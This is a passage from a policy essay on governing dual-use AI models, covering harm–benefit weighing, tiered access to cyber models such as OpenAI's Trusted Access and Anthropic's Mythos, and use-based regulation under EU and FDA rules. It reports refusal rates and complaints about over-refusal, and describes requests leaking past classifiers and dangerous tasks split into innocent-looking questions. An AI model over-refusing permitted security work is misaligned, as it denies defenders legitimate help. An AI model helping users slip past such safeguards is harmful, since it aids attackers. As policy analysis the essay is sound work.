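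Developers should apply the same discount to benefits, as NTIA's definition does. If existing models already provide nine-tenths of both the harm and the benefit in the example, the release adds 90 units of harm and 890 of benefit, a net gain of 800. A developer that counted only the added harm but the whole benefit would report a gain of 8,810. The net gain also depends on what other models can actually do, so the tests of whether rival models matched Claude Fable 5 mattered.

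### Harmless use can pay for harmful use

The most serious problem with the first version is dilution. Suppose consumer chat doubles from 300,000 sessions to 600,000 and nothing else changes. The extra conversations cause 60 units of harm but add 300 units to the allowance, so the developer has 1,020 units to spare instead of 780. The model could now pass with 70 units of harm per thousand security sessions, compared with 58 before chat doubled. The rule would therefore permit more harm to the victims of cyberattacks, who get nothing from the extra conversations.

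The reverse can also happen. If all the programmers moved to a competitor, the allowance would fall to 480 units and the harm to 600. The model would then fail, although it would be no more dangerous to patients or banks than when it passed.

A supporter could reply that the total limit should be fixed rather than grow with use. Under a fixed limit of 1,680 units, doubling chat would leave less room for harm in security. American regulators apply a similar idea to pesticides, counting exposures from different uses against one limit. But heavy use alone would bring a model to a fixed limit. At 900 units per million sessions, this model would reach it after about 1.9 million sessions, even if every user were better off.

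The second version has a form of the same problem, because the total does not depend on who gains and who loses. Fischhoff's earlier work supplies the best argument for weighing, but he rejects this way of doing it. He criticises analyses that accept a policy if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. The losers may never have heard of this principle, and may not win often enough elsewhere to make up for their losses.

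Fischhoff proposes instead that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. In his example, a middle-aged worker chooses to live beside a chemical plant for the cheap housing and short commute. A child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived faces the same risk but gets nothing in return.

In the example, security use passes the second version on its own, with 800 units of benefit and 380 of harm. It might still fail Fischhoff's test. A bank gains if it finds its flaws before attackers do, but another bank's customers may lose their savings. The test would be met only if those customers gained enough elsewhere, perhaps from the model's medical advice, or were compensated.

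Taken literally, Fischhoff's test would block almost any widely used technology, because somebody always loses. He accepts that nobody can ask every citizen about every risk, and intends the result to be a presumption that people can dispute. If a technology failed the test, its proponents would have to offer the losers a better deal or explain why it deserves an exception. That seems a reasonable demand of a developer whose model is beneficial overall but harmful in one use.

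### One uncertain number can decide the answer

The second version also depends heavily on rare disasters. The example counts ordinary harms, such as missed diagnoses and stolen databases. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance, in every million sessions, that the model helps someone cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe causing 8 million units of harm would add an expected loss of 8,000, which would cancel the net benefit, and a larger one would reverse the verdict. The first version is more sensitive because its margin is only 780 units, so at the same odds a catastrophe causing more than 780,000 units of harm would block the release.

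Nobody knows such odds well. If the catastrophe would cost 20 million units, the answer depends almost entirely on its probability:

| Chance per million sessions | Expected loss | Benefit less all harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | −12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 7,800 |

By comparison, a developer that underestimated every ordinary harm by half would be off by only 900 units. Even if it spent years measuring medical errors and coding mistakes precisely, its decision could still depend on a guess about something that has never happened.

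Koessler and colleagues explain why the guess is difficult. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates rely on models and expert judgement. Companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose a low estimate, and a detailed calculation can make that estimate look more reliable than it is. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking the disaster into steps and asking a different group of experts about each one. For a biological attack, one group could estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. This would make it harder for anyone to steer the result, though all the experts could still be wrong.

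The answer also depends on whether the danger grows with use. If the threat comes from one skilled group that will try once, more ordinary users add benefit without adding danger. After a billion sessions, the net benefit in the example would be 8 million units, and a single 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would outweigh it only if the loss were more than 8 billion units. The benefits of ordinary use could therefore justify almost any one-off risk if the chatbot were popular enough, which is the same dilution problem on a larger scale.

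One response is to give large losses extra weight. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear limit that does this. It caps the yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 10 people at 1 in 100,000, one that kills 100 people at 1 in 10 million, and one that kills 1,000 people at 1 in a billion. Each time the deaths increase tenfold, the permitted likelihood falls a hundredfold, whereas a limit based only on the expected number of deaths would fall tenfold.

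In the example, the Dutch approach could reject a model that the plain sum would approve. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million units has an expected loss of 1,000, which leaves a net benefit of 7,000. Suppose the developer gives extra weight to losses above 10,000 units, in proportion to their size. A loss of a million units is 100 times that threshold, so it counts 100 times over. Its expected loss becomes 100,000, and the model fails by a wide margin. If the extra weight began only at a million units, the model would pass. Risk-averse weights can reflect how much a society fears disasters, but the developer would still need the missing estimate of how likely those disasters are.

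### Limits on each use as well as the total

Many supporters of weighing would therefore combine it with limits that no benefit can override. Barrett and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which advises developers to stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act sets the same two tests as the Code of Practice, one for each risk and one for the overall risk.

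Several industries already combine a fixed limit on risk with weighing costs against benefits. In the British system, a risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. In a middle band below that limit, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say this standard is vague and discourages innovation. The advantage of the combined approach for AI is that a developer could weigh harms against benefits where mistakes are limited and correctable, but could not use those benefits to justify risking a catastrophe.

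The caps need to be higher than the tolerances, or the combination adds little. If the developer capped each use at its tolerance, medicine and security would both fail, as they do under the strictest-use rule. If it set the caps at three times the tolerances, medicine would pass with 2 units against a cap of 3, and its large benefits would count in its favour. Security would still fail, with 19 units against a cap of 15. The multiple of three is arbitrary, and developers would have to justify whatever figure they chose, which is hard when they seldom state their tolerances as numbers.

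Under these caps, the developer would have to remove 80 of the 380 units of harm from security use before releasing the model. Improving the model's coding or medical advice would not change this requirement. Professionals whose identity the developer could verify cause only 20 of the 380 units, so the developer could leave their access alone and restrict what everyone else can do.

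## The view that access should be split into tiers

Supporters of tiered access agree that a developer should keep every use within its limit, but they don't think the developer has to offer everyone the same model on the same terms.

### Where the idea came from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why a developer can't separate safe uses of a model from dangerous ones by publishing only part of it. Anyone who knows enough to use dual-use software at all can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run the full chatbot.

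Shevlane's alternative was structured access, which lets people use a model in limited ways without possessing it. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through a hosted service. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

Shevlane noted that a developer could distinguish between users as well as uses. A developer that didn't want its model to diagnose patients could leave medical text in the training data and turn away customers who wanted diagnoses.

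*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, ranging from keeping everything private to publishing everything, including the training data. In between are staged release, a hosted service, an interface that other programs can call, and a downloadable model. More open levels make outside research easier and misuse harder to control. A developer can also choose who gets access, but Solaiman considered this unreliable for downloads because people can pass on the files. The weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company began releasing it through a hosted service in 2022.

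Tiered access puts a model at several points on this scale at once, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, whereas Solaiman placed each model at one point at a time.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies tiered access to cybersecurity, arguing that defenders should get better access to AI than attackers. It sets out three approaches (promoting access, managing it, or denying it by default) and discusses how to match a model's capabilities to different defenders. Defenders that run critical systems but have immature security may need the most help, though a developer has reason to worry about how well they would protect a dangerous model.

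*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking each request against the user's credentials. If someone asked a sensitive question about the proteins on a virus's surface, the system would place the question in a risk category and check whether the user had the right biosafety certificate. It would then answer or ask the user to complete verification. For other requests, it might only keep a more detailed log, or refuse outright. This should make it harder to get help with a dangerous task by splitting it into innocent-looking questions, because the system would by default refuse doubtful questions from anyone without a real credential.

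### What a developer can vary

A developer can vary who gets access, how capable a model they get, which requests it answers, and how closely their use is monitored. It could admit anyone who passes an automated identity check, which is practical for thousands of people. Choosing each organisation individually tells the developer more about its users, but takes longer and gives the developer more power over them.

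Developers usually limit requests with classifiers, but they can also limit what the model returns. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can prompt a model directly. Anthropic therefore built Mythos 5 into a product that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer gets much of the defensive value but can't ask the model to write an attack. Some risk remains because a description of a flaw also helps anyone who wants to exploit it before the owner fixes it.

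Besides using a fallback for the public, a developer can remove refusals or add skills for trusted users, and these two changes carry different risks. OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often, so it gave users better access to abilities that GPT-5.5 already had. OpenAI also trained that model's successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to find unknown flaws and combine them into attacks. An impostor who gets into the top tier can do more harm with a model that has had this extra training.

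Closer monitoring can make up for fewer restrictions. OpenAI's action plan on cybersecurity, as TechInformed describes it, sets higher requirements for users as models become more capable or permissive. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can reduce a user's quota, move them to a lower tier or remove their access. It can only detect abuse if it can see what people are doing, so it warns that its permissive models may not be available to customers who want no record kept of their requests.

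A tiered scheme can treat some models as unsafe for any audience. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would offer the most capable systems only to identified users, with logging and revocable access. It also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a full-scale example of tiered access. It began in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity and the first it had directly trained to find software flaws. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer interruptions from the safeguards. Security teams that needed a more capable or permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme. Members still had to follow OpenAI's usage policy, and the company continued to prohibit stealing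 data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

OpenAI has since released a series of models for its most trusted users:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Individuals and organisations approved for the top tier |
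| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected customers in the top tier, with the rest to follow |

GPT-5.4-Cyber could check programs for malware and flaws without their source code. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared answers at three levels of access. The company asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The public version of GPT-5.5 flagged or refused the request, but could offer safer help, such as a program to check for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

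OpenAI then asked both models to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to carry out the attack and tested it successfully on a practice server. The request was acceptable in the second case because OpenAI was confident that the user had permission to attack the site.

In August, OpenAI reorganised access under Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, removes the outer safeguards from its general models. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%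 of them, the Blue version 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

Blue made almost no difference on this test because the model's own training still led it to refuse. The test covers only advanced work, so Blue may be much more useful for reviewing code or investigating malware. But a professional hired to break into a client's systems needs Red. Even the previous Red model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the requests, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. Defenders have had similar trouble with other companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

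Applicants for either tier must verify their identity, secure their accounts, make legal declarations about their work and accept monitoring and limits on use. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in, which makes it harder for an attacker to get in with a stolen password.

The size of the programme is less clear. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was scaling up to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, but these figures don't show how many people had already joined. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that the company expected verification to take time.

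### Broad access or a small group

At first, OpenAI's programme was much more open than Anthropic's. Axios reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI argued that defenders everywhere needed help because attackers were already experimenting with AI and existing models could already find flaws. It also thought a company shouldn't decide centrally who could defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI preferred objective criteria such as identity checks, and planned to automate them over time.

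Anthropic gave Mythos to only a small group of defenders because wider release required safeguards that did not yet exist. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an update on the programme, Anthropic said that no developer, to its knowledge, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber abilities. It was also hard to make such safeguards precise enough to allow legitimate work. In the meantime, the small group could find and fix flaws before similar models reached everyone else.

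The companies' later decisions suggest that their disagreement had less to do with principle than with the models they had at the time. OpenAI argued for broad access when its best cyber model was at the High level, but it rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and turned 948 of them into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI also released this model to a small number of approved customers first.

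Anthropic, by contrast, has widened access. In June it gave 150 more organisations access to Mythos, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Since October, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos-level access through Anthropic's verification programme. The company extended access to verified government security teams on 30 November, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer a restricted model to the public and take applications for more permissive ones, though OpenAI still limits its strongest cyber model to part of its top tier.

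Early access has helped defenders find many flaws. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000. But Anthropic (2026) admitted two days later that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Defenders still have to fix the flaws they find. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports that Patch the Planet, a project that helps maintainers of open-source software, had identified 1,885 possible flaws and produced 661 fixes, of which maintainers had accepted 458. Some of the other findings may be false alarms, but early access is worth much less if defenders can't fix flaws as fast as they find them.

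### The example with tiers

Suppose the developer in the invented example leaves verified professionals with the full model and sends everyone else's security requests to a weaker one. The weaker model causes 3 units of harm per thousand sessions. The leak rate is 5%, and the leaked requests cause the original 24 units per thousand. The average for the public is

0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 24 = 4.05

The developer also adds medical safeguards, such as a check for symptoms that need urgent care, which reduce medical harm from 2 units to 0.8. Every use is now within its limit:

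| Use | Harm per 1,000 sessions before | Harm with tiers and safeguards | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Consumer chat | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Medical | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Security, verified professionals | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Security, everyone else | 24 | 4.05 | 5 |

The model therefore passes the strictest-use rule, which had blocked it before. But the result depends heavily on the leak rate. If L is the leak rate, the public's security use reaches its limit when

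3(1 − L) + 24L = 5

This gives L = 2/21, or about 9.5%. The calculation assumes that leaked requests are no more harmful than the average request, which is optimistic because the people most determined to get past a safeguard may also be the most dangerous. If leaked requests are three times as harmful, at 72 units per thousand, the highest acceptable leak rate falls to 2/69, or about 2.9%. At the original leak rate of 5%, harm would be 6.45 units and the scheme would fail. The developer therefore needs to know both the leak rate and how harmful the leaked requests are.

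Reducing leaks isn't always enough, because the weaker fallback model also does harm. With a twofold safety margin, the limit would be 2.5 units, and the scheme would fail even with a perfect classifier. It could also fail without that margin if the developer replaced the fallback with a better model every year, because the fallback's own harm could eventually exceed the 5-unit limit for security use.

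The verified tier also has little room for error. If impostors accounted for 5% of its sessions and were as harmful as the general public, the tier's average would rise from 4 units to exactly 5.

Tiers also reduce the model's benefits to users. Suppose the classifier wrongly reroutes 5% of coding sessions to the weaker model, and every rerouted session loses 40% of its benefit. The 30,000 coding sessions lose 120 units of benefit, and the 14,250 public security sessions that go to the weaker model lose another 228. The total loss is 348 of the original 8,900 units, or just under 4%.

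This is much better than withholding the model, since users keep 8,552 units of benefit. Its advantage over releasing the model to everyone is less clear. The security tiers prevent about 299 units of harm but remove 348 units of benefit, so someone who added up harms and benefits would reject them. The medical safeguards prevent another 96 units of harm, which raises the whole package's net benefit to 8,047 units, slightly above the 8,000 from unrestricted release. But the developer could add those safeguards without any tiers.

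The case for tiers in this example therefore depends on something the simple sum leaves out. The victims of attacks may be entitled to a limit, however much programmers gain, or unrestricted access may carry a small chance of disaster. If tiers prevented an expected loss of just 50 units from such a disaster, they would be justified.

### Who gets the better model

In the example, almost two-thirds of the lost benefit would have gone to security users outside the verified group. Some of them are criminals, but others are students, volunteers and employees of small companies who want to protect their own systems.

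Critics object that, in practice, tiers favour large, well-connected institutions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company's success used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, and now it also depends on access to models. The AI companies choose who gets that advantage and make money from it. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 early participants in its programme, eight of them banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock. Most of the others were technology or security companies.

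O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that large companies can afford the contracts that come with vetted access, but the maintainers of the open-source software they rely on often can't. Those maintainers then face automated tools that find flaws in their work, without the same help to fix them. O'Shei accepts that a head start for some defenders is useful, but argues that everyone else still has to prepare for similar models becoming widely available.

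Small businesses also have reason to worry. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites a Verizon report finding that at least one in five cyber incidents the previous year targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those attacks exploited a software flaw, a kind of attack that advanced models could speed up.

The companies have responded with money and free services. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security and offers projects free scans. Credits don't give a volunteer more hours to check reports and write fixes, though. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and pays for experts to check findings before maintainers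 receive them.

Favouring a few large organisations can also help people outside them. If the maker of a web browser fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whereas a bank that repairs its own login page protects mainly its own customers. This is a good reason to give early access to people who maintain widely shared software, whether or not they work for a rich company, but a weaker reason to put a large bank ahead of a small one.

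Small organisations can also get help through their suppliers. OpenAI plans to reach hospitals, schools and water companies through security vendors and the firms that manage their computers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that approved vendors have been able to build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into products for their customers since June. A village water company then doesn't have to run an advanced hacking tool itself, but the vendor becomes responsible for much of the oversight. TechInformed notes that attackers already abuse the remote-access software such firms use. In one security company's data, this abuse accounted for 26% of detections, more than any other type of campaign against customers' devices.

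Another reply is that most organisations don't need the best model. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies could already find plenty of flaws with cheaper, widely available models. Aisle, a security company that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used data-transfer program, while Mythos Preview found one. But if cheaper tools are good enough for defenders, they may be good enough for attackers too, which would weaken the case for tiers.

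Splitting access into tiers doesn't settle who should make the decisions. Shevlane expected the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, but doubted that publishing models would fix this, because people who download a model can use it as they like but gain no say over how others use it. Wider availability may also help those who already have power. For example, making workplace surveillance software easier to download would help employers, since employees are in no position to use it on them.

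Shevlane's answer was to put structured access under outside rules. Governments or independent bodies could set standards for who gets which capabilities, just as governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children. OpenAI's preference for objective criteria is a partial step towards this, though OpenAI still writes the criteria. In some fields, a developer could rely on decisions that others have already made. For example, medical regulators decide who may practise as a doctor, so a company offering a less restricted medical model could ask users for a medical licence instead of deciding for itself who qualifies.

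## The view that each use, not the model, should be regulated

A developer that asks for a medical licence before unlocking a medical model relies on a judgement that a medical regulator has already made. Supporters of the fourth view would rely on such judgements much more, letting hospitals, banks, app makers and the authorities that supervise them decide how much risk to accept in each use. The developer would mainly have to give them accurate information about the model. It wouldn't have to combine their risk tolerances, because each would apply only to the use it was set for.

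### What the model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their first example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, but plenty of honest emails do the same. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. To be sure that its model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write any emails.

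The same problem arises with other kinds of misuse. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about laboratory work, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A developer can't stop these people by making its model harder to jailbreak, because none of them needs a jailbreak.

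Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's answers. For example, email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They made the argument again in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, advising governments to make society more resilient rather than try to keep capable models from people who would misuse them.

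The number of a model's errors that go uncorrected also depends on where it is used. Suppose a model wrongly blames a strained muscle once in every 1,000 questions about chest pain, so that a million questions produce 1,000 wrong answers. If the patients are at home and all of them believe the model, all 1,000 errors go uncorrected. If they are in a hospital where nurses catch nine mistakes in ten, 100 get through. The developer can measure the model's error rate, but only the hospital can measure how many errors get past its nurses.

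Narayanan and Kapoor claim less than their title suggests. They exclude over-reliance on bad medical or legal advice from their argument, and say that studying the model makes sense there. They also want developers to train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally listed nonconsensual sexual images as another exception, but corrected this because a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, since honest users would lose much less than if models refused all requests to write emails.

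Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either kind are unhelpful. The correction about nude images suggests one way to decide where a safeguard belongs. If a model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, refusing both makes sense only when the harmless ones are worth little.

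### Intended purpose in European law

The EU's AI Act follows this approach in part. It classifies a system as high-risk based on the purpose intended by the company that supplies it. Some systems qualify because they are part of a product that already needs an independent safety check, such as many medical devices. Others qualify because the Act lists their purpose, such as scoring loan applicants, marking exams or sorting job applications.

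Suppose a bank buys a general assistant to draft letters and later has it score loan applicants. Under the amended law, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the system's risks, keep records and arrange for people to oversee it. The original supplier has to give the bank technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the system. But the supplier owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

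The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for developers to rely on that exception. If a company presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a company whose advertising promoted it. A developer that markets one chatbot for everything could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system before any bank uses it.

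The draft is not binding, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Even with guidelines, the purpose of a general system can be hard to determine, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out, so regulators who classify systems by purpose will have the most trouble with those that have the widest range of uses.

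The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody can say whether this part of the law works. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers delayed them mainly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of them, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date.

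The EU regulates AI partly by intended purpose, but it also has separate duties for general-purpose models that depend on what a model can do. The Code of Practice gives developers a way to meet those duties. The amending law also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that a provider can break this rule without intending any such use, if people could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system and the provider lacked adequate safeguards. A business that only uses the system breaks the rule only if it sets out to make the images. European lawmakers thus put most of the duty on the provider in a case where Narayanan and Kapoor also think a blanket refusal is justified despite its drawbacks.

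### Intended use in American medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress exempted software for clinicians that meets four conditions, which are described in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse scans or signals from the body. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The professional must also be able to review the reasons for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

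The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It now generally leaves alone a program that gives a clinician a single recommendation, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) notes that the agency still oversees software that replaces clinical judgement or affects urgent care. A program that predicts whether a patient will have a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is still a device, according to an FDA example quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*.

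The FDA also changed its policy on wellness products, such as watches that track sleep. In 2025 it treated any product that estimated blood pressure as a medical device, because blood pressure is closely tied to disease. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the new policy depends more on what the seller claims. A watch that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product, but MeriTalk reports that it loses this status if the company implies a medical use.

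General chatbots fall almost entirely outside the FDA's rules for medical devices. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said of services that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion". In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots were still outside the agency's remit. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who works on medical devices, told the publication that most generative tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers limit them to tasks such as paperwork, which don't make a product a medical device.

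In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI that comes close to the fourth view. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's proposal to evaluate the finished product that people use, "not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general model on which other companies build products. The FDA would assess these products somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first testing their knowledge and safe behaviour and then reviewing evidence from real cases. In some trials the product would run alongside normal care without affecting it. The agency would expect stronger evidence from products that act more independently or could do more damage if they were wrong.

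Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two difficulties that a regulator of uses can't avoid. A product may begin a conversation with general information and end it by telling the patient what to do, so it can drift out of its intended use within a few minutes. A health product can also change because another company has updated the model it is built on. The FDA asked how manufacturers should detect such changes, and whether developers might voluntarily give it confidential files about their models. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it does not propose or make any change in policy.

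### The same model in three places

Suppose a developer sells one model as a consumer chatbot, an app company builds a health product on it, and a hospital supplier uses it in a tool that suggests diagnoses.

| Setting | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | No FDA review if it provides general information and its maker makes no medical claims | Must tell people they are talking to AI; high-risk if its maker intends or promotes a high-risk use |
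| Health app for patients | A wellness product if its maker claims only to support healthy habits; a device if it offers to diagnose or treat | A medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat, and then usually high-risk from August 2028 |
| Hospital tool | Exempt if a clinician can review its reasons and it meets the other conditions; otherwise a device | A medical device, and usually high-risk from August 2028, even if a clinician checks the answer |

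A patient with chest pain could type the same words into all three and get the same wrong answer. A nurse might catch the error in the hospital, but a patient at home has to judge the answer alone. The FDA's paper raises the possibility that this makes products for patients riskier. Yet the chatbot, which has the fewest checks around it, also faces the fewest legal requirements. Regulators who go by intended use rely on what the seller says the product is for, which can be very different from what people do with it. Whatever its maker intends, hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every week.

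An American company could in principle sell all three products without FDA review if it chose its claims carefully and left the final decision in the hospital to a clinician. That may be fine for the hospital, because the clinician is a real safeguard, but nobody would enforce the invented example's medical tolerance in ordinary chat. Some patient advocates want the FDA to close this gap. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health.

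Not all hospitals want the responsibility that this view gives them. Groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Barrett and colleagues reasonably propose that each organisation take on the risks that it has more information about, or more ability to reduce, than others in the chain. The developer would then be responsible for how often the model misreads chest pain and for warning customers before an update, while the hospital would be responsible for whether a nurse checks the result.

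### Drugs and pesticides

Regulators have long dealt with other products that have many uses. The FDA approves a drug for its maker to sell as a treatment for particular conditions, and it can restrict who supplies the drug. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. When the FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, the agency required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests.

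Doctors prescribed thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, for years before the FDA approved that use in 2006. This was legal because American doctors may prescribe a drug "off-label", for a condition outside its approval, although its manufacturer generally may not promote such uses. Off-label prescribing gave many cancer patients an effective treatment early, but it often rests on weak evidence. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

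Drugs are approved for specific uses, and prescribing them for anything else is called off-label. Most uses of a general-purpose model are off-label in this sense, since nobody has approved them individually. Society tolerates off-label prescribing because the decision rests with a doctor, who knows the patient's history, has trained for years and can lose a licence for being reckless. A clinician can play the same role for a hospital tool, but nobody does in consumer chat, so the precedent gives little reason to accept unapproved uses there.

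American rules on pesticides are stricter. The Environmental Protection Agency approves a pesticide for specific crops and places, and using it in a way that conflicts with the label is illegal. Only certified applicators may use the most dangerous products, such as paraquat, a weedkiller so poisonous that a single sip can be fatal. These applicators resemble the verified professionals in a tiered scheme.

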